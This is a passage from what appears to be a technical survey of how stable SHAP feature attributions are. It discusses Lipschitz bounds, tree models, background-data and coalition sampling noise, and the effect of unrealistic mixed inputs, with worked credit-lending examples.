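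The tree does treat the applicant differently at the two inputs, because it checks savings at one and the repayment record at the other. But SHAP values can jump even when the tree checks the same features. Let the baseline be (1, 0, 0), someone with a long credit history, and let the applicant be (0.2, 0.49, 1). The tree checks only this applicant's history and savings, and the SHAP values are (1/2, 0, 1/2). If the repayment record rises to 0.51, the SHAP values become (0, 1/2, 1/2). The applicant is still in the same leaf, and the tree still does not check their repayment record. The SHAP values change because the tree's output changes for mixed inputs that combine the baseline's long history with the applicant's repayment record.

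Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) that marginal SHAP values for a tree ensemble are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending every split across the whole input space. The values can therefore change only by jumping between cells. The lending tree has four leaves but eight grid cells, so an applicant can cross into another cell without leaving a leaf. Conditional SHAP values need not follow this pattern, because the distribution used to fill in the absent features can vary with the known ones.

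Large ensembles usually make each jump smaller. In a forest that averages 100 trees with outputs between 0 and 1, crossing one split in one tree changes any payoff by at most 0.01 and any SHAP value by at most 0.02. But deep trees have many splits, and a small change in the input may cross dozens of them.

### A bound on the change

If no payoff can change quickly, the SHAP values cannot either. Lin and colleagues turned this into a theorem. For two inputs x and x′ with attributions φ(x) and φ(x′),

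‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ removal factor × summary factor × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The removal factor limits how fast any payoff can change. The summary factor covers the step from payoffs to attributions, and for Shapley values it is 2√d, where d is the number of features.

For the baseline and marginal rules, the removal factor is L, the model's Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by a distance r, the model's output and every payoff change by at most L × r. Under the baseline rule, the mixed inputs move no further than the input itself, because the values taken from the baseline stay fixed. A marginal payoff is an average of baseline payoffs, so the same limit applies to it.

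The summary factor follows from Shapley's formula. A marginal contribution is the difference between two payoffs. Each payoff changes by at most L × r, so the contribution changes by at most 2L × r. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such contributions, so it also changes by at most 2L × r. If all d SHAP values change by that much, the length of the combined change is √d times as large, or 2√d × L × r.

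The conditional rule has a larger removal factor, L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute value the model can output, which is 1 for a classifier that outputs probabilities. M limits how fast the distribution of the absent features can change as the known features change. It is 0 if the features are independent. If they are strongly correlated, a small change in a known feature can greatly alter which values are plausible for the others, so the payoff can change even if the model is nearly flat.

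Lin and colleagues give a formula for M when features are normally distributed. If two standardized features have correlation ρ and any others are independent, M is ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). This is about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.99, and it is infinite at 1.

One experiment used a logistic regression with four features and coefficients of about 5, 0, 3 and 1. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the model's Lipschitz constant L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector, or about 1.5. Under the baseline and marginal rules, the attributions can move at most about 5.9 times as far as the input. If the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, the limit under the conditional rule is about 18.

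Several common alternatives to Shapley's formula would not lower the theorem's limit. Lin and colleagues prove that the summary factor is 2√d for every linear method whose attributions stay between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. These methods include the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, and leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time from the full set. RISE has a factor of √d, which halves the limit, but it only averages the payoffs of coalitions that include a feature, without subtracting the payoffs of those that exclude it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of attributions "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

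### Making the model smoother

If L controls the stability of SHAP values, they should be more stable in a model with a smaller L. Lin and colleagues first checked this on the logistic regression, making 50 random changes of each size to each of 50 inputs. The largest observed changes in SHAP values stayed below the theoretical limit, and multiplying the coefficients by a constant raised the observed slope in proportion. The conditional rule gave the largest changes, but they were finite even when two features were perfectly correlated, a case where the formula sets no finite limit.

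They then trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, which lowers an upper limit on L. One task was to use 11 measurements of a white wine to predict whether its rating would be above 6. With so few features, they could evaluate all 2,048 coalitions. SHAP values changed less as weight decay increased, whichever removal rule they used. The same happened for image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, with small patches of the image as the features. Accuracy barely changed on the wine data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but heavy weight decay reduced it on ImageNette.

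A flatter model also tends to give smaller SHAP values, so the differences between them could shrink even if the ranking of features stayed just as erratic. But Lin and colleagues found similar improvements when they compared attributions by correlation, which does not depend on their overall size, so smaller values alone do not explain the improvement.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, had reached a similar bound that allows exceptions and applies when zeros replace the absent features. If the model's output changes by at most L times the distance for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs of inputs, the SHAP values should change by at most 2√d × L times the distance for a share 1 − β. They also trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on each layer's Lipschitz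 constant. Stricter limits gave steadier attributions, though these came from a gradient-based approximation to SHAP. They also measured stability by the absolute size of the changes, so some of the improvement may come from differences in scale.

Allowing exceptions seems well suited to trees, where most nearby pairs get the same output and a few straddle a split. But β may be much larger than α. Khan and colleagues state that the two become nearly equal if inputs containing exact zeros are very rare in the data. The lending tree is a counterexample. Suppose all real applicants are within 0.1 of (0.5, 1, 1), half of them on each side of the split. None has a zero, so the condition is met. All of them get the loan, so α is 0 however small L is. Yet half of all pairs straddle the split and get different SHAP values. If a model is smooth on real data but not on the mixed inputs, its SHAP values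 can still jump.

### Where the bound does not help

Lin and colleagues assume that L is finite. This is true of most neural networks but not of decision trees, because a tree's output can change by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. The bound for a tree is therefore infinite, so the theorem cannot rule out a jump in its SHAP values, although they may still be stable.

A finite L may not be reassuring either. A neural network could replace the lending tree's split on x₁ with a steep ramp that shifts the weight from savings to the repayment record as x₁ goes from 0.49 to 0.51. For the applicant with full marks on both, the prediction would stay at 1 along the ramp, but the SHAP values would still go from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1/2, 1/2). The change would now be continuous, but L would have to be about 50, because the output for the mixed input (x₁, 1, 0) rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.02.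 Measuring the slope only near the applicant would miss that steep rise.

For large networks, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes the exact value of L as intractable. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives an upper limit, but the product grows quickly with the number of layers. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024.

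If a classifier outputs a probability, each SHAP value is between −1 and 1, so the attributions for any two inputs can differ by at most 2√d, whatever the model. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if L times the distance between the inputs is less than 1. With an L of 1,024, the inputs would have to be within about 0.001 of each other. The barely visible random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues added to ImageNet pictures had a length of about 12. For a change of that length, the theorem would improve on the 2√d bound only if L were below about 0.08.

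Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative and suggest basing bounds on the model's behavior near a particular input. Such bounds could be much tighter, but the lending tree shows that they would also have to cover the area around every mixed input. Khan and colleagues also found their bounds to be loose. Across seven datasets and four types of classifier, the share of pairs with steady SHAP values was on average 0.04 to 0.76 higher than their theorem predicted. In that test they set the cutoff for "nearby" at the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby.

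### Intervals for SHAP values in trees

Trees need a different approach. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give each SHAP value as a range. They keep the input and the tree's splits fixed and ask how much the SHAP values could change if the training data had included a few more people.

A leaf's output is usually the share of its training examples that belong to the predicted class. If 20 of the 60 examples in a leaf are positive, the output is 20/60. One more example of unknown class would make it 20/61 or 21/61, which is barely a change. But two more examples in a leaf with 2 positives out of 5 could make the output as low as 2/7 or as high as 4/7. The user chooses the total number of extra examples, and the method finds the placements that make each SHAP value as low and as high as possible. For a single tree, these limits are easy to compute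 exactly because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. For forests, the intervals are approximate and may be too wide.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on a tree that predicts diabetes, with two extra examples. For one patient whom the tree classified as non-diabetic, the sizes of the three largest SHAP values were:

| Feature | SHAP value (size) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
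| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body mass index both rank clearly above age, but their intervals overlap, so a doctor should not conclude much from which of the two ranks first.

The researchers also retrained their models on 100 random resamples of the training data and recorded how much each SHAP value varied. Features with wider intervals tended to have SHAP values that varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees, perhaps because retraining also moves the splits, which the intervals hold fixed. In forests, the intervals were wider where the prediction was less certain.

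A narrow interval does not mean that similar patients would get similar SHAP values. If every leaf of the lending tree held thousands of training examples, the intervals on both sides of the split would be tiny, but half of the credit would still move when x₁ passed 0.5.

### Should an explanation be steadier than the model?

Khan and colleagues describe two patients with the same diagnosis, identical symptoms and similar backgrounds. A clinician would expect the same factors to explain both predictions. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues make such consistency a requirement in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026). They argue that a weather forecasting system becomes less dependable if small, routine variations in its data lead to very different explanations of similar forecasts. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under such variations.

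An index like this cannot be the only goal, because a method that gave every applicant the same numbers would get a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues say that their index should complement tests of faithfulness, and Khan and colleagues note that robustness can conflict with correctness. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* combines both concerns in one certificate, which requires the explanation's faithfulness to stay above one threshold and its instability below another. For deep networks, it smooths the explanations and estimates a limit on their instability from data, so it does not need L.

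Smoothing SHAP values loses information. In the lending tree, averaging them evenly over both sides of the split gives (0, 1/4, 3/4). This is a reasonable summary for a group of applicants near the split, but it is not the attribution of any of them. It also hides that the tree uses savings for some applicants and the repayment record for others. Someone auditing the tree would want to know that, and so would an applicant deciding whether to build up savings. Similarly, if a model gives two nearly identical patients the same diagnosis for different reasons, a clinician who expects the reasons to match is wrong about the model, and a steadier explanation would not correct that mistake.

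When SHAP values jump because the model has started to use different information, the complaint should be about the model. This defense of SHAP does not cover every jump. When the applicant's repayment record rose from 0.49 to 0.51 in the example with the long-history baseline, the tree followed the same path, checked the same two features and gave the same answer. The SHAP values changed only because the tree's output changed for mixed inputs that described neither the applicant nor the baseline. Someone who wants to know how the tree reached its decision can reasonably blame that jump on the explanation.

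## How much SHAP values vary in practice

Examples like the lending tree show that SHAP values can jump, but researchers have to measure how much they vary for real models and data. Some test input stability by changing the input slightly, and others test run-to-run variation by rerunning SHAP on the same input. The two are easy to confuse because SHAP values estimated by sampling differ a little on every run, even when the input stays the same.

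### The first tests with changed inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of input stability that researchers still use. For an input x with attribution φ(x), they search the nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

This ratio estimates a Lipschitz constant for the explanation near x, whereas the bound by Lin and colleagues starts from the Lipschitz constant of the model. In most tests, x′ could differ from x by at most 0.1 in each feature. SHAP explanations are slow to compute, so the search was limited to 40 per input, compared with 200 for faster methods. The main comparison was with LIME, which samples random variations of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the closest variations the most weight.

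Their simplest test used artificial data with two features. With a linear support vector machine as the classifier, SHAP and LIME gave neighboring points similar attributions. With a two-layer neural network, both methods' attributions varied considerably between some neighbors, and the methods often disagreed with each other. The linear result is unsurprising because, by the formula for linear models, the ratio above cannot exceed the largest weight.

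Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola next trained random forests on standard datasets from the public UCI repository and explained 200 test points from each. In one example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical inputs received considerably different attributions. The ratio is hard to interpret for a forest, though, because its SHAP values jump at splits. If they jump by 0.02, the ratio is 0.2 for inputs 0.1 apart and 20 for inputs 0.001 apart. The estimate therefore depends partly on how close to a split the compared inputs are.

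COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has categorical features, for which tiny changes make little sense. The researchers instead compared real people from a test set of about 600, with logistic regression as the classifier, and showed the pair with the largest ratio. A group of 600 contains about 180,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is weak evidence about the typical one.

One study added random noise to an image of an MNIST digit and found that the explanations changed considerably, while the probability of the predicted class barely moved. LIME's explanations changed the most. The study concluded that methods such as SHAP and LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient-based methods.

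Some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured may be sampling noise. No practical method can evaluate more than a tiny fraction of the coalitions of an MNIST image's pixels, and they do not report fixing SHAP's random choices or averaging over several runs. This may be why their result seems to conflict with the example of the maximum function, where the Shapley values were exact and hardly moved when the gradient flipped.

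Later researchers have nevertheless treated SHAP's instability as settled. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) left SHAP out of their stability tests on eight tabular datasets because of its "known instability", citing the 2018 paper among others.

### Realistic changes to the input

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, use plausible counterfactuals rather than a worst-case search, which may find inputs that no real person would have. A counterfactual for a refused applicant is a similar applicant whom the model would accept. The researchers generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE, pooled the results from several random seeds, removed duplicates and kept the K nearest to each person. They then measured how much each feature's SHAP value differed between each person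 and their counterfactuals.

Käsbohrer and colleagues ran their comparisons on four datasets common in fairness research, with logistic regression, a neural network, and single, boosted and bagged decision trees. They used the same background data in every comparison. They conclude that small, realistic changes can greatly shift feature importance.

But a counterfactual lies on the other side of the decision boundary, so its SHAP values have to change. The researchers explain the model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of one half. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of getting the loan are −0.8 and a counterfactual with a higher income has log-odds of 0.3. The sum of the SHAP values must then rise by 1.1, by the efficiency axiom.

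If a rise in income increases the predicted log-odds by 1.1, income's SHAP value in a logistic regression would also rise by 1.1 and no other value would change, because the log-odds are linear. In a neural network, income's value might rise by 1.5 while debt's falls by 0.4, although the debt itself is unchanged. The SHAP values then change by a total of 1.9, and the change in the prediction accounts for 1.1 of this. Only the other 0.8 would be a sign that the explanation is less stable than the prediction.

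This matters most when Käsbohrer and colleagues compare demographic groups. If one group's members tend to be further from the decision boundary, their nearest counterfactuals are also further away, so their SHAP values will probably change more. The researchers therefore report each group's distance from the boundary as a diagnostic.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, imitate errors in business records, such as a rounded income or a late update. They make 20 noisy copies of each input by adding random noise to every numerical feature, with a standard deviation of 3% of the feature's value. Their stability score is

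1 − (average weighted change in the SHAP values) / (weighted size of the original SHAP values)

The top-ranked feature gets the most weight, the second-ranked gets half as much, the third gets a third as much, and so on. A score of 0.85 means the weighted change was 15% of the explanation's original size. The SHAP values came from TreeSHAP, so sampling noise does not affect these scores. Each model's score is an average over 100 test inputs.

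| Model | Customer churn | Credit risk | Staff attrition | Staff attrition, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LightGBM | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are programs for boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. For the last column, the researchers added artificial examples of employees who had quit, because only 16% of the real employees had. This made the explanations less stable for every model. With LightGBM, some employees scored 0, meaning that 3% noise changed their SHAP values by at least the size of the values themselves.

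Most of the averages are reassuring, but the test was fairly gentle. Categorical features, which make up 13 of the 20 features in the credit data, received no noise. The algorithm also rescales the features before adding noise, so 3% noise is not 3% of a salary. If the rescaling subtracts the mean, an employee with a nearly average salary gets almost no noise.

Văduva and colleagues checked whether inputs with less stable predictions also had less stable explanations, though they did not hold the predictions fixed. The rank correlation was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the boosted models. They infer that at least 80% of the variation in the boosted models' explanation stability scores is independent of the prediction. That is probably an overestimate, because the explanation stability score is divided by the size of the explanation and the measure of prediction stability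 is not, which could lower the correlation by itself. Still, they found many inputs with stable predictions but unstable SHAP values.

They also calculated Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio and converted it to a score between 0 and 1. Random forests scored 0.84 and LightGBM 0.14, a much wider gap than on the researchers' own score, where the two models averaged 0.93 and 0.86. They attribute the wider gap to erratic SHAP values for unimportant features, which count fully in the ratio. Units may also contribute, because TreeSHAP software normally explains a forest's probability but a boosted model's log-odds, which have a wider range, and the ratio does not correct for that.

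### Repeated runs on the same input

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a woman whose loan application a credit model rejects with high confidence. In one run, the three top-ranked features are the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and application, they are her savings, checking account and credit history. She would try to fix entirely different things depending on which list she saw.

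To find out how common this is, the researchers used four tabular datasets: two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. They used separate random seeds for training the model and for drawing the 100 background rows, and changed one seed at a time to compare the effect of retraining with that of redrawing the background. Five runs gave ten pairs to compare for each input.

Retraining the model usually changed the SHAP values more than redrawing the background data did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. Only the variation from redrawing the background is a fault in the explanation, because two separately trained models can work differently, and then their SHAP values should differ.

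On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the top-ranked feature for an FT-Transformer (a neural network designed for tables) differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs when the background rows were random. Counting pairs makes the disagreement look larger than counting runs would, because if one run in five has a different top feature, four of the ten pairs disagree. The feature with the largest average SHAP value came first in 70.2% of individual runs, compared with 96% to 97% on German Credit and the diabetes data.

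The budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of this dataset's ten features, so the disagreement here should come only from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so its runs also differ in which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples.

### Why ranks change when the numbers barely do

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between the SHAP values from different runs and found almost no disagreement. A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose two features have exact SHAP values of 0.020 and 0.015, and sampling adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each. The typical distance between two runs is only 0.01. But the noise in the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of about 0.007, more than the gap of 0.005, so the features often swap ranks.

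A larger background dataset makes marginal SHAP values less noisy. Each value is an average over background rows, so its noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows.

| Background rows | Noise in each value | Runs with the wrong order | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,600 | 0.00125 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

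Computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, so the last line takes 16 times as much as the first. No fixed number of rows is enough for every input, because the gap between two features can be arbitrarily small.

Whether the distance between SHAP values or their rank matters more depends on how they are used. Someone who reads 0.020 and 0.015 as "about the same" is unaffected when the two features swap places. But a bank that sends each refused applicant a list of the main reasons may send a different list each time it computes the values.

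The contrast between the two measures is also partly due to how Hwang and colleagues set their cutoffs. They count a distance as large if it exceeds the distance expected from dividing a total of 0.4 among the features at random. For ten features, their formula gives a cutoff of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP values from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those for the full training data. The cutoff was more than ten times these averages, so they were almost certain to find almost no large distances.

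For ranks, the researchers compare the top three features with those from a random model that shuffles a shared ranking. Their cutoff is the average distance between two such shuffles, and lists of three that differ by one feature are already above it. On Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, 49% of pairs exceeded the cutoff, meaning they had a different top three. That is a lot for a method that is supposed to explain one fixed prediction. But it does not mean that the rankings vary more than the shuffles do, because two shuffles of ten features would differ in their top three about 57% of the time, even at the lowest level of shuffling that the researchers consider.

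### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP values generally varied more for uncertain predictions (predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the feature rankings could vary more for confident predictions, depending on the type of model.

Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset fell seriously behind on their payments. If the model's average prediction is 0.067 and it confidently gives someone a probability of 0.02, the ten SHAP values must add up to −0.047, an average of about −0.005 each. If no single feature dominates, the gaps between them will be tiny, and a little noise is enough to reorder them. When a model is confident simply because a bad outcome is rare, its prediction is close to the average, so there is little difference for the SHAP values to explain.

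### Better backgrounds

Choosing the background rows more carefully reduces the variation somewhat. A method called Compress Then Explain selects 100 rows that together resemble the full data as closely as possible. It lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit.

K-Means replaces the data with 100 cluster centers, each standing for a group of similar people. This made the SHAP values more repeatable, but on Give Me Some Credit they were three to eight times as far from the values for the full training data as those from random rows were. For the decision tree, 89% of K-Means explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random rows. The tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks' outputs did not match between the sampled and full-data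 runs.

However, the model's output for an average person can differ from its average output. Suppose half of a cluster owes $2,000, the other half owes $6,000, and the model refuses anyone who owes more than $5,000. The cluster's center owes $4,000 and is accepted, so K-Means counts the whole cluster as accepted, although the model would refuse half of it. Changing the background changes the payoffs, so K-Means gives consistent SHAP values, but for payoffs that differ from those of the original background.

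### Sampling the coalitions

Kernel SHAP values can vary even with a fixed background, because with many features the method can evaluate only some of the coalitions. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) traces this variation to how the method chooses coalitions. The paper groups coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP includes every coalition in the first layers, which have the most weight, then samples at random from all the others.

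With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP evaluates all 30 in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from more than 32,000 candidates, so two runs will have few of them in common. The researchers' alternative, ST-SHAP, completes each layer in order until the remaining budget is too small to cover the next one. Here it evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of 1,150, it draws none at random, so every run gives the same answer.

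Kelodjou and colleagues explained each input 20 times and checked whether the same four features ranked highest each time. With ST-SHAP, the top four were always the same when the sampling budget completed a layer of coalitions. Its linear approximation matched the model's outputs on the sampled coalitions about as well as Kernel SHAP's did.

They then propose using layer 1 alone, which requires only two coalitions per feature. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last, plus an equal share of the amount needed to correct the total. This method is fast and gives the same scores every time, but those scores can be wrong.

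For example, suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a job and either savings or a guarantor, and ignores the applicant's phone number. The baseline applicant has none of these. For an applicant with all four, the exact Shapley values are 2/3 for the job, 1/6 each for savings and the guarantor, and 0 for the phone number. In layer 1, no feature adds anything when added first, and only the job adds 1 when added last. The job therefore gets 1/2, and the four features share the remaining 1/2 equally. The job ends up with 5/8 and each other feature with 1/8, including the phone number, which the model ignores.

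On real data, the layer 1 scores ranked the features much as exact SHAP values did, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 1. The sizes of the scores were less reliable. For a random forest on credit card data, they predicted the exact values barely better than giving every feature the same score.

Fixing the random seed is an even simpler way to get repeatable results, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it. The applicant would get the same list of reasons every time, even though a different seed might have produced another one.

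A fixed background may also explain why some studies find hardly any run-to-run variation. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) took 50 inputs from each of four datasets and explained each input 50 times. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical values on every run, which they attribute to the large number of samples. They used the same background dataset for SHAP and LIME and do not mention redrawing it between runs. If it stayed fixed, their result is compatible with that of Hwang and colleagues, who redrew the background every time.

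### Reporting the variation

Hwang and colleagues recommend computing each explanation several times and reporting the whole distribution. Conti and colleagues use such distributions to decide how much of a feature ranking to trust. They measure how separate two features' scores are across runs, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation between their means gives about 0.55 and a gap of four gives 0.98. The user sets a minimum separation, and the method returns the largest k for which the top k features are all at least that far apart. The features with SHAP values of 0.020 and 0.015 in the earlier calculation would score 0.55 with 100 background rows, so a user who set a higher minimum would not be told which came first.

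Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also retrain the model, each time on a new random resample of the data. They illustrate the need for this with a cancer dataset in which three different splits into training and test data all led to perfect classification, but with different genes on top. Their score for a feature is

(share of runs in which it contributes) × (median contribution)² / (standard deviation)

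where the contribution is the total size of its SHAP values across all inputs, and the median leaves out the runs where that is zero. In a simulation with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information, a single SHAP run gave the most informative one a score of zero. With 1,000 resamples, eight of the ten ranked among the top 12. Ten resamples did equally well by that count.

This distribution is useful to a scientist deciding which genes to test in the laboratory, but it would be the wrong one to show an applicant whom a bank has refused. The bank used one particular model, and an average over models it might have trained could give weight to features that the actual model ignored.

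### Separating noise from a response to the input

Sampling noise can make SHAP values look sensitive to the input when they are not. If the noise is independent from run to run and equally large at both inputs, the expected squared distance between two estimated explanations is

(distance between the exact explanations)² + 2s²

where s² is the sampling variance of one explanation, added up over its features. The second term does not shrink as the inputs get closer, but the denominator in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio does. Suppose the exact SHAP values are identical at two inputs, but noise makes the estimates differ by 0.01. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.1. If they are 0.001 apart, it is 10. A search for the largest ratio makes this worse, because it favors unlucky runs.

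A test of input stability therefore has to fix the run-to-run variation or average it out. Averaging m runs at each input reduces the second term to 2s²/m. Using the same background rows and coalitions for both inputs removes the independent noise, but the result then holds only for that choice of rows, so the test is worth repeating with others. Researchers can also estimate 2s² by running SHAP repeatedly on unchanged inputs, then check whether changing the input has a larger effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) takes this approach to study how grouping numerical features into ranges affects SHAP and LIME. It uses thousands of explanations on US census data to compare the effect of grouping with that of changing the random seed.

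Several earlier tests avoided or reduced this sampling noise. The gradients that Ghorbani and colleagues studied require no sampling. Lin and colleagues evaluated every coalition in their wine experiment, and Käsbohrer and colleagues removed one source of noise by keeping the background the same. Văduva and colleagues used TreeSHAP for the scores in the table above. When they repeated their test with LIME, the scores were lower, such as 0.52 instead of 0.94 for LightGBM on the original attrition data. LIME draws a new random sample for each explanation, so that gap does not show how much more sensitive LIME is to changes in the input.

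Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no such precaution, so we can't tell from their results how much of SHAP's instability came from the changed inputs. The TreeSHAP results are better evidence that SHAP values themselves can respond strongly to small changes, and the size of the response depended heavily on the model. On the oversampled attrition data, the same 3% noise changed the explanations by an average of 13% of their size for CatBoost and 30% for LightGBM.

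## Evaluating the model on unrealistic inputs

Under the baseline and marginal rules, SHAP runs the model on inputs that combine one person's values with another's. If the features are correlated, many of these combinations describe people who could not exist. Suppose a refused applicant earns $25,000 a year, and the background data include someone who earns $200,000 and has an $800,000 mortgage. To compute the applicant's SHAP values, SHAP runs the model on an input that combines the $25,000 income with the $800,000 mortgage. No bank would have granted that mortgage, so the training data contain nobody like this, and the model's output is an extrapolation.

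Some combinations of feature values are impossible by definition. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two values come from one person and the third from another, the third will almost never equal the product. Similarly, if a bank's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP might run it on an income of $50,000, a debt of $10,000 and a ratio of 3.

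These inputs make up a large part of the calculation. Under the marginal rule, only the empty and full coalitions are certain to use inputs that match real people. With ten features, the other 1,022 coalitions all mix values from two people.

### Models that agree on every real applicant

Suppose two models decide who gets a credit card, using two features that are each 0 or 1: whether the applicant has a high income and whether they have a large mortgage. In the data, half of the applicants have both and half have neither. One model approves everyone with a high income (output 1), and the other approves everyone with a large mortgage. The two models make the same decision about every real applicant, so no test on real data could tell them apart.

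Let a be a model's output for a high income without a mortgage, and b its output for a low income with a large mortgage. Neither combination occurs in the data. For an applicant with both features, the marginal payoffs are 1/2 with nothing known, (1 + a)/2 with income known, (1 + b)/2 with the mortgage known and 1 with both. Averaging over the two orders gives

income: (1 + a − b)/4
mortgage: (1 − a + b)/4

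| The model approves applicants with | a | b | Marginal: income, mortgage | Conditional: income, mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a high income | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| a large mortgage | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| either | 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The marginal values differ only because of a and b, the outputs for people who do not exist. If the model's score has no upper limit, these outputs could be anything. With a = 5 and b = 0, income would get 1.5 and the mortgage −1, although every real applicant scores 0 or 1.

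Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but training often has to choose between nearly interchangeable features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how boosting makes this choice. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal shared by income and mortgage, and the remaining errors slightly favor income in later trees. Over many trees, the credit concentrates on whichever feature came first. Their simulation included five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the SHAP values within that group became steadily more concentrated.

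### How far apart two models' SHAP values can be

Lin and colleagues prove a bound for changes to the model that resembles their bound for changes to the input. For two models f and g with d features,

‖φ(f, x) − φ(g, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × (largest difference between the outputs of f and g)

For the baseline and marginal rules, the theorem uses the largest difference between two models over all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones. For the conditional rule, it uses only inputs that can occur in the data. The income and mortgage models give the same outputs on the data, so their conditional SHAP values must be identical. On other inputs their outputs differ by 1, so the theorem's bound on the difference between their marginal SHAP values is 2√2, or about 2.8. The actual difference is about 0.7.

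A more detailed version of the result covers the cases in between. Suppose two models differ by at most ε within some region, and a share Q of the filled-in inputs for a coalition falls in that region. Then the payoffs for that coalition differ by at most

ε × Q + 2B × (1 − Q)

where B is the largest absolute value that either model can output. When only the applicant's high income is known, half of the filled-in inputs are realistic, so Q is 1/2. With ε = 0 and B = 1, the payoffs can differ by at most 1, and they actually differ by 1/2.

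Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on two logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical in the data, the models' conditional attributions were almost the same, while their baseline and marginal attributions could differ greatly. The conditional rule's advantage shrank as the correlation between those two features fell, because the models then disagreed on realistic inputs too.

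The bound suggests that minor changes to a model, such as storing its weights less precisely, should change its attributions only slightly. For marginal values, though, a developer can't confirm this by checking that the old and new models agree on test data, since test data contain only realistic inputs. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have built models whose SHAP explanations hid their reliance on a sensitive feature.

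Attributions should change when the model changes substantially. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. On the wine data, the correlation between the old and new Shapley values fell to nearly zero once all the weights were random, while for integrated gradients it stayed around 0.5. SHAP values therefore depend on what the network has learned, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation.

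### The case for conditional removal

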